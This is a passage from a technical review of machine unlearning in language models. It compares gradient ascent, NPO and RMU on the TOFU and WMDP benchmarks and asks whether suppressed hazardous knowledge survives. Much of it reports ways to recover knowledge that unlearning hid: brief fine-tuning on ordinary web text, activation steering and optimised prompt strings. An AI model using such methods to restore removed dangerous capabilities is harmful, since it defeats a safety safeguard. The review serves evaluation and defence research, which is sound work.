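For *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 invent 200 authors and write 20 questions and answers about each. Researchers fine-tune a model on all 4,000 pairs, then try to make it forget 1%, 5% or 10% of the authors. Since the authors don't exist, the model cannot have learned about them anywhere else. A comparison model trained only on the remaining authors shows what perfect forgetting would look like.

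TOFU's *model utility* score is the harmonic mean of nine measurements of how well the model answers questions about the remaining authors, real authors and world facts. A single low value pulls a harmonic mean down sharply. If eight measurements are 0.8 and one is 0.05, the ordinary average is 0.72 but the harmonic mean is 0.30.

*Forget quality* is based on the ratio between the probabilities the model assigns to wrong answers about the forgotten authors and to a reworded correct answer. It is the p-value from a statistical test of whether these ratios are distributed differently in the unlearned model and the comparison model. Researchers usually treat a value above 0.05 as meaningful forgetting. This threshold is easier to pass with a small forget set, because with only 40 questions, covering two authors, the test can miss a difference that it would detect with 400.

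The other benchmark, introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024), tests dangerous knowledge with 3,668 multiple-choice questions about biological, cyber and chemical security. Each question has four options, so random guessing gives 25% accuracy. The questions are used only for testing. The forget set consists of related biology papers and documents from GitHub, and the method has to generalise from those to the questions.

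### Gradient ascent

Ordinary training raises the probability of each training text. *Gradient ascent* reverses this on the forget set by minimising

L_GA(θ) = 𝔼_forget[ log π_θ(y|x) ],

where π_θ(y|x) is the probability that a model with weights θ gives to the answer y after the question x.

Gradient ascent has no natural stopping point. When a simple classifier gives the correct answer probability *p*, each step of ordinary training raises that answer's score in proportion to 1 − *p*, so the steps shrink as the classifier learns. Gradient ascent lowers the score in proportion to the same factor, which grows from 0.1 when *p* is 0.9 to 0.99 when *p* is 0.01. The largest updates are therefore made for answers the model has already forgotten, and they change weights that other answers depend on.

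Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, call the result of gradient ascent "catastrophic collapse". When they used it to remove 1% of the TOFU authors from Llama-2-7B, forget quality peaked at the sixth training step and then fell steeply. With 5% or 10% of the authors, forget quality never reached 0.05. Model utility also collapsed, and the model produced gibberish. Stopping early helps, but they found no pattern in when to stop. Outside a benchmark, a model's owner also has no comparison model and so can't find the peak.

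### The retain term

The usual remedy is a *retain term*, which penalises the model for getting worse on the retain set. The simplest version is *gradient difference*. If L_F and L_R are the ordinary prediction losses on the forget set and the retain set, it minimises

L_GD = −L_F + α · L_R.

A larger α means weaker suppression, and setting α to 0 gives plain gradient ascent.

A retain term slows the damage but doesn't remove its cause, which is that −L_F has no lower limit. A model that guesses evenly among 32,000 tokens has a prediction loss of about 10.4. With α = 1, raising the forget loss from 10 to 30 lowers the total by 20, while raising the retain loss from 1 to 10.4 adds only 9.4. The objective therefore favours a model that does no better than even guessing on the retain data, though training may not find one quickly. Maini and colleagues saw utility drop sharply under gradient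 difference, then partly recover while forget quality declined, as the two terms worked against each other.

*Towards Robust and Parameter-Efficient Knowledge Unlearning for LLMs* (2024) also attributes the large drop in utility that gradient difference causes on TOFU to the method's gradient ascent term. Replacing that term with a bounded loss kept utility much closer to its starting level.

Some versions use a KL penalty as the retain term, to keep the model's word probabilities on the retain set close to the original ones. Others use a forget term that trains the model to answer "I don't know". This avoids gibberish, but Zhang, Lin and colleagues found that such models tend to give that reply to commonsense questions too.

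### Negative preference optimisation

*Negative preference optimisation* (NPO) adapts DPO, the method that trains on a preferred and a rejected text. It treats each answer in the forget set as a rejected text and leaves out the preferred one. With π_ref as the model before unlearning, the loss is

L_NPO = (2/β) · 𝔼_forget[ log(1 + (π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))^β) ].

This loss can't fall below zero. At the start of training the ratio is 1, so with β = 1 the loss is 2 log 2, or about 1.39. Forgetting can lower the loss by at most that amount, however improbable the answer becomes, so a retain term can outweigh the reduction.

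The gradient also shrinks as forgetting proceeds. It equals the gradient of L_GA for each answer, multiplied by

W = 2r^β / (1 + r^β), where r = π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x).

If training has halved an answer's probability, r = 1/2. With β = 1, the weight is 2 × 0.5/1.5 = 0.67, so the answer's gradient is still two-thirds as large as it would be under gradient ascent. Once the answer is a hundred times less likely than before training, r = 1/100 and the weight is 0.02/1.01, or about 0.02. NPO then lowers that answer's probability very little, and its updates come mostly from answers whose probability has fallen less.

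| Ratio r | Weight with β = 1 | Weight with β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1/2 | 0.67 | 0.97 |
| 1/100 | 0.02 | 0.77 |

A smaller β delays the slowdown, and as β approaches zero, NPO becomes gradient ascent. Zhang, Lin and colleagues proved for a simple logistic model that the distance the weights move grows linearly with the number of steps under gradient ascent but only logarithmically under NPO, which therefore still diverges.

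In experiments on the TOFU dataset, only NPO methods achieved meaningful forgetting of 5% of the authors. At 10%, only NPO with a retain term did so while preserving most of the model's utility. Raising the weight of the retain term from 0 to 2 improved both forgetting and utility, but a weight of 5 made forgetting worse again. The retain term likely helps forgetting because the comparison model still writes fluent answers about authors it was never trained on. The retain term preserves the form of an answer while NPO removes the facts, so the unlearned model also gives fluent, wrong answers.

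These results show NPO at its best, because the comparison takes each method at the epoch where its forget quality peaked. *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024) also selects the best epoch, but reports that NPO lost 17% of model utility on average across the three TOFU settings. That test fixed the retain weight at 1, so some of the loss might have been avoidable.

### Representation misdirection

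Li and colleagues penalised activations instead of output probabilities. An early version of their method, called CUT, compared the model's activations on prompts that described it as a novice and as an expert in a hazardous topic. It then shifted the activations on hazardous text in the novice direction. *Representation misdirection for unlearning* (RMU), which replaced CUT, uses a random direction. *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives its two terms, which combine into

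L_RMU = 𝔼_forget ‖**a**′ − c**u**‖² + α · 𝔼_retain ‖**a**′ − **a**‖².

The vectors **a** and **a**′ are the original and current activations at one layer. **u** is a random unit vector, fixed during training, and c sets the target's distance from the origin.

For example, if a layer has only two activations, with **u** = (0.6, 0.8) and c = 10, the target is (6, 8). A token of hazardous text at (1, 2) adds 25 + 36 = 61 to the loss. If training moves it to (5, 7), it adds only 2. If the same change in the weights moves a harmless token from (1, −1) to (1.5, −1), even that small shift adds 100 × 0.5² = 25 to the loss when α = 100.

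If the forget term reached zero, every hazardous token would have identical activations at that layer. Later layers could no longer distinguish hazardous questions from one another, so their output would be useless. RMU changes only the weights of the chosen layer and the two before it, so any facts stored in later layers remain there. The method works less well at middle and late layers, where activations can be longer than the target vector and the forget term may fail to converge.

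CUT attracted attention because of its published results, which compare it with LLMU, a method that combines gradient ascent with a KL retain term. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and MT-Bench scores conversation quality from 1 to 10.

| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cyber | MMLU | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, original | 65.5% | 42.9% | 58.5% | 7.33 |
| Zephyr-7B, LLMU | 59.5% | 38.2% | 45.2% | 1.00 |
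| Zephyr-7B, CUT | 29.3% | 24.9% | 57.0% | 7.20 |
| Yi-34B, original | 76.3% | 45.8% | 72.9% | 7.65 |
| Yi-34B, CUT | 30.9% | 29.2% | 69.0% | 7.11 |

CUT reduced accuracy on questions about hazardous knowledge to close to chance. It lowered Zephyr's MMLU score by 1.5 points and that of the larger Yi by 3.9. LLMU completely destroyed the ability to hold a conversation but left most of the hazardous knowledge in place.

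### What each loss measures

As penalties, the methods differ in what they read from the model and in whether the model can ever satisfy them.

| Loss | What it measures on the forget set | What it leaves unmeasured | Lower limit | Weights it changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | Probability of the exact text | Other wordings, activations, all other text | None | Usually all layers |
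| Gradient difference | Probability of the exact text | Other wordings, activations | None | Usually all layers |
| NPO | Probability relative to the original model | Other wordings, activations | Zero | Usually all layers |
| RMU | Activations at one layer | Output probabilities, knowledge stored in later layers | Zero | Three layers |

None of these unlearning losses measures whether the information is still in the weights. A model can learn to assign a sentence low probability while keeping the fact it expresses. It can also scramble its activations on hazardous text even though its later layers could still process normal activations as before. A low unlearning loss therefore doesn't show whether fine-tuning would bring the knowledge back.

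Unlearning can also leave a trace by making the true answer too improbable. A model that was never trained on facts about an author gives the true answer about the same probability as false ones, whereas too much gradient ascent pushes the true answer's probability below theirs. TOFU's forget quality detects this, but WMDP accuracy doesn't, because it counts only whether the chosen option is correct.

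### Where in the network the change falls

In *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026) translated TOFU from English into Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on TOFU's fictional authors, trained it to forget 1% of them, and compared its activations on the same questions before and after unlearning. Their main loss was DPO with "I don't know" as the preferred answer, plus a KL penalty on the retain set. Unlearning could change every weight in the model.

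In the first two-thirds of the layers, the activations at the last token of each question pointed in almost the same direction as before unlearning. They diverged sharply in the remaining layers, where the model turns its internal representation into words. Chinese was a partial exception, because its activations changed somewhat more in the earlier layers. Xiang and colleagues conclude that the model still encodes the question much as it did and that unlearning mainly suppresses the answer.

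Results across languages fit this account. A model trained in Turkish on the authors answered only 11% of questions correctly in English, yet unlearning the English translations lowered its score on the Turkish questions by 55 points. The model apparently drew on the same internal knowledge for the English questions, though it could seldom express that knowledge in English.

The layer measurements are weaker evidence about where the knowledge is stored. Training a model to begin its reply with "I don't know" must change the late layers at that token, since they determine the next word. Direction is also a coarse measure, because even unrelated questions produce activations with similar directions in these models. In the study's distance measurements, the average activation had shifted by a roughly constant amount at every layer in most languages, so the early layers had changed too. The unlearned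 model also remained clearly different from the model before it was trained on text about any of the authors.

The layer measurements concern DPO, but tests of gradient ascent and NPO in the same study showed similar effects across languages. The measurements don't describe RMU, which is designed to change activations at its chosen layer.

### The format of the forget data

Since gradient ascent acts on particular strings of text, the format in which the owner writes the unwanted facts affects what the model forgets. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, tested this on a version of WMDP with overlapping questions removed. They presented the facts to Llama 3 8B as plain sentences or as multiple-choice questions, and also tried related text that didn't necessarily contain the tested facts. In each case, they chose the strength of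 unlearning so that accuracy on the retain set fell by no more than 5%.

Gradient difference worked best when the forget set used the same multiple-choice format as the test and the loss covered only the answer. That setting favours the method and is unrealistic, because an owner cannot predict how users will phrase their questions. RMU did better than gradient difference when the unlearning text was only related to the test. Deeb and Roger suggest that RMU generalises more, which makes sense if hazardous texts on the same subject have similar activations even when they share few sentences. Plain sentences gave the best balance across methods.

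Restricting the loss to the important words didn't always help. On a set of historical events written as plain sentences, applying the loss only to the year made no significant difference. The answer-only loss may therefore do better in the multiple-choice setting largely because it matches the test.

Broader generalisation is useful if the forget set is only a sample of what the model should forget, as with WMDP. It could be a disadvantage if the target is a single biography, because a method that scrambles everything resembling the forget set is more likely to damage what the model knows about other people.

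### Cost on general benchmarks

Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, compared LLMU with RMU on two forget sets, WMDP and a noisy collection of Wikipedia articles about biology. They chose settings that brought accuracy on the unwanted subject below 20% while keeping MMLU above 50% and MT-Bench above 5. Perplexity on ordinary web text was not part of the selection, and there the methods differed enormously:

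| Model and forget set | Original | LLMU | RMU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, WMDP | 7.90 | 30,300 | 8.49 |
| Zephyr-7B, biology | 7.90 | 2.13 billion | 10.3 |
| Llama-3-8B, WMDP | 13.6 | 25.7 | 16.5 |
| Llama-3-8B, biology | 13.6 | 2,870 | 38.6 |

Guessing evenly among Zephyr's 32,000 tokens would give a perplexity of 32,000. After LLMU training on the biology articles, the model's perplexity was far higher, which means it assigned almost no probability to many ordinary words. It still scored above 50% on MMLU, which only requires it to rank four letters. A multiple-choice benchmark can therefore miss severe damage to a model's writing.

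RMU did not always preserve accuracy better than LLMU. When Llama was trained to unlearn the biology articles, its accuracy on the other MMLU subjects fell from 64.1% to 54.6% with RMU and to 60.7% with LLMU. Removing all of biology is a larger change than removing the knowledge WMDP tests. Some of the articles were also about biologists' lives, so RMU may have scrambled activations on text that had little to do with biology.

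Low WMDP scores should be read with the same caution. The released RMU version of Zephyr scored 14.6% on the biology questions, below the 25% expected from guessing, because it often gave no valid answer. When it did answer, it was right 39.1% of the time. *Probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models*, another forum post, reports that NPO and RMU lowered Llama-3-8B's score on the same benchmark from 73.2% to 26.6% and 28.0%. The NPO model produced incoherent text whatever the prompt, so the similar scores don't mean that the two methods were equally successful.

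Xiang and colleagues compared the losses more recently in their multilingual experiments. They trained a separate version of Gemma2-9B on the authors in each of the five languages, then applied DPO, gradient ascent and NPO with the same retain penalty. The table shows the average drop in the forget score, on a scale from 0 to 100, in the language of the original training.

| Loss | Unlearning in the training language | Unlearning in another language |
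|---|---|---|
| DPO with "I don't know" | 89 | 29 |
| Gradient ascent | 74 | 57 |
| NPO | 80 | 27 |

Gradient ascent removed less knowledge when applied in the training language than in another language, where it removed about twice as much as the other losses. For the model trained in Chinese, unlearning the English translations lowered the Chinese score by 79 points, while unlearning the Chinese text lowered it by 40. The larger drop could mean more thorough forgetting or general damage to the model. The published retain set scores can't show which, because they cover only DPO on Qwen. Each figure for Gemma also comes from a single run.

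Papers on newer methods report a smaller loss of task performance than with RMU. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) uses null-space projection and reports lower WMDP accuracy than RMU on Phi-1.5B and Zephyr-7B, with slightly higher MMLU accuracy.

### Damage to nearby knowledge

Unlearning losses harm some subjects more than others, and an average over many subjects doesn't show which. When Maini and colleagues used gradient difference to remove 5% of the TOFU authors from Llama-2-7B, the model's answers about the remaining invented authors deteriorated sharply, even though the retain term covered them. Answers about real authors deteriorated less, and answers about world facts hardly changed.

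CUT had a similar effect on Zephyr. The model retained its accuracy on college biology and college computer science, but its accuracy dropped greatly on virology and computer security, the MMLU subjects closest to the forget set. A virologist or a security team would therefore notice a loss that the 1.5-point drop in overall MMLU accuracy barely shows.

The choice of retain set contributed to this. Li and colleagues had prepared harmless biology and computing texts to use as the retain set, but CUT worked better with general Wikipedia text because training on closely related material retaught the model some of the unwanted knowledge. General text protects general ability, but it gives the loss no information for distinguishing hazardous virology from ordinary virology.

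With small forget sets, the damage to retained knowledge can be modest. When Xiang and colleagues used DPO to remove two authors from versions of Qwen trained in a single language, the forget score fell by 77 to 95 points and the score on the remaining authors fell by 6 to 11. A version trained in all five languages lost only 3 to 5 points on the remaining authors after unlearning in one language. It lost about one point after unlearning in all five, even though this removed the two authors almost completely in every language. This may be because the retain term used ten retain examples for every forget example, so unlearning in five languages also trained the model on five times as many retain examples.

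## Does suppressed knowledge come back under probing or fine-tuning?

Researchers first looked for knowledge left in an unlearned model mostly by prompting the model in different ways. *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs* (2024) examined a model trained to forget Harry Potter and found that several strategies extracted more of that knowledge than the standard test had. In later tests, researchers train probes on a model's activations, or fine-tune the model briefly and prompt it again.

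Deeb and Roger give removal an exact meaning. Take a question whose answer nobody could work out from general knowledge, such as whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. If the true answer were different, the training data would differ, and so would the trained weights θ. An unlearning procedure *U* has removed the answer *Y* only if the weights it leaves behind carry no information about it:

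I(*U*(θ); *Y*) = 0,

where I is mutual information. Nobody can compute this for a language model, so the tests look for signs that the value is above zero.

Fine-tuning can raise a model's score on suppressed knowledge either by making information still in the weights accessible (*recovery*) or by teaching the information again (*relearning*). Only recovery shows that unlearning failed to remove something, but many papers use "relearning" for both.

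### Fine-tuning on some facts, testing on others

Deeb and Roger distinguish knowledge recovered by fine-tuning from knowledge newly taught by it. They randomly split the removed facts into a set T for fine-tuning and a set V for testing. The facts must be independent, so that learning those in T doesn't help the model infer those in V. For example, knowing that Juan Carlos I became King of Spain in 1975 doesn't help date the release of Pac-Man. If fine-tuning on T still restores the answers in V, those answers must have come from the weights. This can happen because unlearning suppressed both sets together, so training that reverses the suppression for T tends to reverse it for V.

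They built four datasets for Llama 3 8B: dates of twentieth-century events, groups of MMLU subjects with little overlap, 785 WMDP questions left after aggressive removal of near-duplicates, and random birth years for invented people. Each run used 628 questions for T and 157 for V. The result is a recovery rate,

accuracy on V of the unlearned model after fine-tuning on T / accuracy on V of the original model after the same fine-tuning.

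For facts from the model's original training, the recovery rate was at least 88% with all three unlearning methods: gradient difference, RMU, and training on wrong answers. Deeb and Roger again limited the drop in retain accuracy to 5%. Allowing a larger drop did not remove much more knowledge. On the historical dates, they made RMU so strong that retain accuracy fell to 25%, and fine-tuning on T still brought the dates back.

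The recovery rate somewhat overstates how much knowledge returned, because guessing alone scores 25%. Suppose the original model scores 65%. An unlearned model that retained none of the facts would still score 25% by guessing, for a recovery rate of 38%. A model with a recovery rate of 88% would score 57%, keeping about 80% of the original model's lead over guessing. By either measure, most of the knowledge was still there.

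### The facts that stayed hidden

Results differed for the invented birthdays, which could not have been in any model's original training data. Deeb and Roger therefore fine-tuned Llama on them before unlearning them. RMU's recovery rate was high again, but the rates for gradient difference and for training on wrong answers were below 35%.

The 35% rate is close to what guessing would produce. In a related experiment, they taught a model the birthdays until it scored 98%. If the original model here did about as well, a rate of 35% corresponds to an accuracy of 34%. As a control, they also fine-tuned a model that had never learned the birthdays on T. Its best score on V was 31.2%, so the birthdays in T reveal almost nothing about those in V. The small gap between that score and the 25% expected from guessing may come from picking the best of many fine-tuning settings.

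The test could also have missed hidden birthdays. A model might suppress each person's birthday separately, in which case training on some people would not help with others. To check this, Deeb and Roger built a model that they knew still contained the birthdays. They taught it the birthdays while changing only the first half of its layers, then made it unlearn them while changing only the second half. Unlearning reduced accuracy on the forgotten birthdays to 35%, while accuracy on other people's birthdays stayed at 82%. Fine-tuning on T brought accuracy on the forgotten ones back to 83%. The test can therefore detect fine-grained suppression, at least in an artificial case, which makes it more likely that gradient difference removed most of the birthdays in the main experiment.

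Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes shallow changes that later training can easily undo. If so, benchmarks such as TOFU, which also add their facts by fine-tuning, may overstate how thoroughly unlearning removes knowledge from original training. The birthday result was sensitive to small errors in the dataset. In an earlier version, a few names appeared twice with different birthdays, and the facts did come back. Deeb and Roger found the error only after a reviewer asked about duplicates.

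### Recovery from ordinary text

Fine-tuning can reverse unlearning even when the training data contains none of the removed facts. Doshi and Stickland trained their unlearned models on OpenWebText, a general collection of web pages, for 1,000 steps, though 100 were usually enough. The table gives accuracy after unlearning and after this further training.

| Test | Model | Original | LLMU | RMU |
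|---|---|---|---|---|
| General biology | Zephyr-7B | 64.6% | 7.4% → 64.7% | 9.7% → 59.9% |
| General biology | Llama-3-8B | 69.6% | 11.7% → 71.3% | 13.6% → 69.5% |
| WMDP biology | Zephyr-7B | 66.3% | 18.5% → 66.2% | 14.6% → 65.7% |
| WMDP biology | Llama-3-8B | 71.0% | 3.0% → 72.7% | 10.8% → 72.0% |
| WMDP cyber | Zephyr-7B | 42.0% | 14.3% → 41.8% | 10.6% → 41.1% |
| WMDP cyber | Llama-3-8B | 46.6% | 1.0% → 47.1% | 6.0% → 46.8% |

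Part of each rise in score came from the models giving valid answers again. The rest is hard to explain unless the models recovered suppressed knowledge. A short run on miscellaneous web pages can't teach the answers to hundreds of specialist questions, and eleven of the twelve scores stopped within two points of the original model's. If the models had been learning biology from the web text, there would be no reason for their scores to stop near that level.

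Changing only the prompt recovered much less knowledge. Doshi and Stickland added worked examples, reworded the questions and translated them. They report that accuracy rose by up to 1,750%, but this was from 1.0% to 17.8%, which is still worse than guessing.

Researchers disagree about how closely the fine-tuning text must relate to the forgotten subject. BLUR, an earlier benchmark, concluded that text on that subject restores the most knowledge. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) points out that BLUR trained for one pass over datasets of different sizes, so the larger ones received more updates. When each dataset got the same number of steps and was judged by its highest score during training, most of the advantage disappeared. For a model trained to forget Harry Potter, even placeholder Latin worked about as well as text about Harry Potter. However, the score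 in that comparison counts words shared with the original model's answers, so some of the gain may come from the model recovering fluent English.

Yoon and colleagues' TOFU experiment is cleaner. They made Llama-2-7B unlearn ten invented authors, then tested it on each author's full name. They fine-tuned it either on other questions about the same ten authors or on questions about the full names of different authors. The questions about different authors restored more of the forgotten names under all three unlearning methods. This counts as recovery because those questions did not supply the forgotten names. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, the questions about the same authors restored none, although they contained the names being tested. Yoon and colleagues attribute this to sentence form. Unlearning had apparently suppressed the wording of the answer along with the name, and when training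 on other authors restored the wording, the name came back too.

Fine-tuning on unrelated text does not always restore suppressed knowledge. In *Beyond Forgetting* (2026), which tests variants of representation misdirection, a small number of samples from the forget set or a related one fully restored the knowledge, but unrelated samples did not. Training on one WMDP subject also restored the other. Biology texts contain no answers about computer security, so this result resembles Deeb and Roger's split. The unrelated samples may have failed because there were so few of them, or because of the particular losses tested.

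### Reversing unlearning without new training

Xiang and colleagues restored forgotten TOFU answers without changing the unlearned model's weights. They took the model that knew all the authors, made a second copy forget a different group of authors, and compared the activations of the two on the same questions. The average difference at each layer gives a direction **g**, scaled to length 1, that represents what unlearning does in general. In the model under test they then changed the activations **h** at a few neighbouring layers to

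**h** − α‖**h**‖**g**,

where α sets the strength. This recovered about half of the lost performance on Qwen2.5-7B and 90% on Gemma2-9B. Random directions of the same size recovered much less. The direction came from English questions alone but also restored some answers in the other four languages, most of all in Chinese.

A direction computed from other authors cannot contain the forgotten authors' biographies, so this result is good evidence of recovery. The percentages are upper bounds because Xiang and colleagues chose α and the number of layers using scores on the forgotten facts. They found the same pattern after gradient ascent and NPO.

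These results seem to conflict with the birthday results, since TOFU's facts also enter the model by fine-tuning. Evidently, facts learned that way are not always easy to remove. The studies differ in too many ways to explain the conflict. They used mostly different losses, and Deeb and Roger did not try to reverse unlearning through the activations.

### Probes on an unlearned model's activations

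A probe can look for an answer before the model's last layers suppress it. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026) begin *Do LLMs Really Forget?* by arguing that activations can keep an answer that the output doesn't reveal. The model's final step multiplies the hidden state by a matrix W to give every possible next token a score, then turns the scores into probabilities. Adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the probabilities, so scores of (2, 1, 0) and (7, 6, 5) give the same result. If moving the hidden state along a direction **v** adds nearly the same amount to every score, information along **v** hardly affects the text.

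Let S be the sensitive answer, R the hidden state, Z the next token and C the text so far. μ_S is the average position along **v** when the answer is S, τ² is the variance of random noise around it, and ε measures how unequally a step along **v** changes the scores. Under some assumptions about the noise,

I(S; Z | C) ≤ ε² Var(μ_S)  and  I(S; R) ≥ ½ log(1 + N(μ_S)/τ²),

where N(μ_S) grows with how widely the averages are spread. Training can push ε to zero, so that the output reveals nothing, without touching the quantities on the right. The theorem shows that such concealment is possible. Whether unlearning produces it is a matter for experiment.

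Reisizadeh and colleagues probed unlearned models by training a new output layer on the activations at each depth. They trained it on 80% of the questions about the material to be forgotten, then had it write answers to the other 20%. In one example from a benchmark of news articles, Llama-2-7B after unlearning with NPO gives the year of a party as 2004, but a probe four layers from the end gives the correct year, 2005. Across three benchmarks, the probes usually recovered more than the models' own outputs did. RMU appeared to suppress knowledge well in earlier work that used linear probes on multiple-choice questions, but it leaked more than NPO when the probe had to write out the answer.

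These probes may have learned some of the answers themselves, since a new output layer for Llama-2-7B has about 131 million weights. The split between training and test data also seems to be by question, so in TOFU the training set would contain other facts about the same people. Reisizadeh and colleagues report no probe on a model that never saw the forget set, so it is unclear how much of the score reflects knowledge left in the model after unlearning.

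In image classifiers, probe accuracy can overstate how much suppressed knowledge remains unless it is compared with the accuracy for a network retrained without the forgotten data. In *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026), a method called SSD reduced a network's accuracy on the forgotten class to 0%, but a linear probe on its features still identified 70.2% of the pictures from that class. After another method, SCRUB, the probe identified 46.0%, which the paper describes as close to retraining. Features that distinguish the remaining classes evidently also help identify a class the network has never seen, so only part of SSD's 70.2% reflects knowledge retained from the forgotten pictures.

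*Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) also argues that a probe's accuracy should be compared with a baseline. It reports that gradient ascent, NPO, RMU and training on "I don't know" all changed what a model wrote but left a detectable sign that it had memorised the text. *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (2026) found that, after unlearning, probes on two reasoning models still distinguished the two kinds of prompt used in unlearning with 93% to 99% accuracy, compared with 99% before. As with the harmfulness probes described earlier, this accuracy does not show how the models behave.

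A failed probe is also weak evidence that knowledge has been removed. Deeb and Roger note that linear probes do poorly on RMU models whose knowledge other attacks can still extract. Probes do seem to be of some use in predicting attacks, though. *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (2026) measured the knowledge remaining in the representations of models with up to seven billion parameters and found that it correlated strongly with the success of later attacks.

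### When fine-tuning teaches the answers

Recovering knowledge through fine-tuning shows that it was never removed only if the same fine-tuning would not have given the answers to a model that never had them. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with Phi-1.5, a small model released before TOFU, a benchmark about invented authors, existed. The researchers turned TOFU into multiple-choice questions, fine-tuned Phi on 100, 200 or 500 of them, and tested it on the rest. Its accuracy rose significantly, although it had never read about the authors in the test. The invented biographies and their wrong options must share patterns that a model can pick up. Higher accuracy on TOFU after fine-tuning on the retained authors therefore doesn't prove that the model still had knowledge of the forgotten ones.

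The problem is more obvious when fine-tuning uses the forget set itself. Reisizadeh and colleagues fine-tuned unlearned versions of Llama-2-7B for 75 steps on a small part of the news texts the models were supposed to forget, then tested the models on the whole forget set. "Verbatim" measures how closely the model's continuation of an article matches the original, and "knowledge" measures how well it answers questions about the news. SimNPO is a simplified version of NPO, and SURE, SAM and PARS add terms or training steps meant to make forgetting more durable.

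| Method | Verbatim | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 56.3 | 63.7 |
| Gradient difference | 22.5 → 73.2 | 53.4 → 57.1 |
| NPO | 0.3 → 41.5 | 41.3 → 50.1 |
| SimNPO | 13.9 → 78.9 | 47.1 → 52.7 |
| SURE | 0.0 → 39.5 | 38.7 → 49.5 |
| SAM | 0.0 → 41.3 | 42.3 → 50.1 |
| PARS | 0.9 → 26.8 | 40.1 → 45.3 |

After fine-tuning, two of the models reproduced the articles better than the original model did before unlearning. Recovery alone cannot explain this, so fine-tuning must have taught them some of the text. The other results probably also mix relearning and recovery. PARS did best, but its paper's text reports a 61% reduction in verbatim recall relative to SAM, while the figures in the table work out to 35%.

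Similar doubts apply to *BLADE* (2026), where unlearning with two newer losses deteriorated after one pass over the forget set, and to part of the evidence in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2025). *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* used six methods to unlearn data from Yi-6B, and fine-tuning once on the entire forget set then brought accuracy on that set back to about 77%, against 78.9% originally. Training on the forget set would be expected to do this whether or not the knowledge had gone. The more informative result is that fine-tuning on retained or unrelated text also improved the unlearned models, though more slowly than fine-tuning on the forget set did.

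### The control with a model that never learned

The remedy is to run the same fine-tuning on a model trained without the forget set. If *A*_U(*b*) is the unlearned model's score after *b* steps of fine-tuning and *A*_N(*b*) is the score of the model that never learned the facts, then

*A*_U(*b*) − *A*_N(*b*)

is the part of the score that fine-tuning alone does not explain. When *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) made this comparison on TOFU, models unlearned with gradient ascent, NPO or "I don't know" answers picked the forgotten authors up again quickly, while the retrained model was slower. The new method in that paper came in between. Even though everyone was training on the answers, the difference in speed indicates that something had survived.

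In image models, the control sometimes picks up the forgotten class more readily than an unlearned model does. In *Source-Free Class Relearning* (2026), one such attack raised a CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy on the forgotten class from zero to an average of about 66%, even though the classifier had never been trained on that class. A SCRUB model reached only about 24%, which a reader would take as a failure of unlearning without the control. *UNO* (2025) compared image generators in the same way. After fine-tuning, all the unlearned models produced fewer images of the forgotten class than the retrained model did on handwritten digits, but more on photographs of faces.

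A negative difference also falls short of the ideal, because a model that learns a subject more slowly than one never trained on it can still be told apart from that model. The slower learning may only mean that unlearning made the weights harder to train.

The difference between the two models shrinks when the budget *b* is very small, because neither shows the knowledge yet, and when it is large, because both learn the forget set perfectly if trained on it for enough steps. Testing at a single number of steps can therefore give almost any result, so the whole curve is more informative. Xu and colleagues match the amount of fine-tuning data to the size of the forget set. Feng and colleagues want researchers to state an "injection budget", a limit on how much information the test itself may put into the model. Deeb and Roger can use long runs because their facts are independent, so more training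 on T teaches the model nothing about V.

For knowledge from original training, retraining a model as the control is usually too expensive. The argument that WMDP knowledge survives unlearning is instead that fine-tuning restores it with too little data to teach it anew. Feng and colleagues cite an earlier test in which fine-tuning an RMU model on five retain-set samples raised its WMDP biology score from 29.9% to 62.4%, compared with 64.4% for the original model. The benchmark has more than a thousand questions, so five samples cannot contain the answers.

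### Broken models and answer formats

Recovery of general ability can be mistaken for recovery of particular facts. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026), gradient ascent reduced Zephyr-7B's general accuracy to 26.3%. Fine-tuning raised it to 54.5% and raised the score on the forgotten subject by 16.5 points. The paper attributes the second gain to a side effect of repairing a collapsed model. The facts may still have been present, but the same gain would be stronger evidence of that if general accuracy had stayed constant. Conversely, facts can seem erased when a model is still too damaged to show them. Three collapsed versions of Llama-3.1-8B recovered at most 1.2 points because fine-tuning did not repair them.

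Whether knowledge appears to come back can also depend on how answers are scored. Feng and colleagues scored multiple-choice questions by the most probable letter and by the most probable answer text. After fine-tuning, unlearned models regained the original accuracy when scored by letter but not when scored by text, most clearly for NPO. Some of what came back may therefore have been the ability to connect a question with a letter.

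Prompts can carry information too. Some attacks place an optimised 100-token string before each question. With a vocabulary of 32,000, such a string can hold about 1,500 bits, and correctly answering 55% of 1,300 four-option questions takes about 1,430 bits (1,300 × 2 × 0.55), so Feng and colleagues conclude that the string might contain the answers. That seems unlikely when an attacker optimises it on fewer than ten questions, but they also showed that a string can raise the score of a model with no unlearning to reverse. An ordinary Llama model went from 39.9% to 53.8% with a string optimised on a model overfitted to the test.

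### A loss that mostly held

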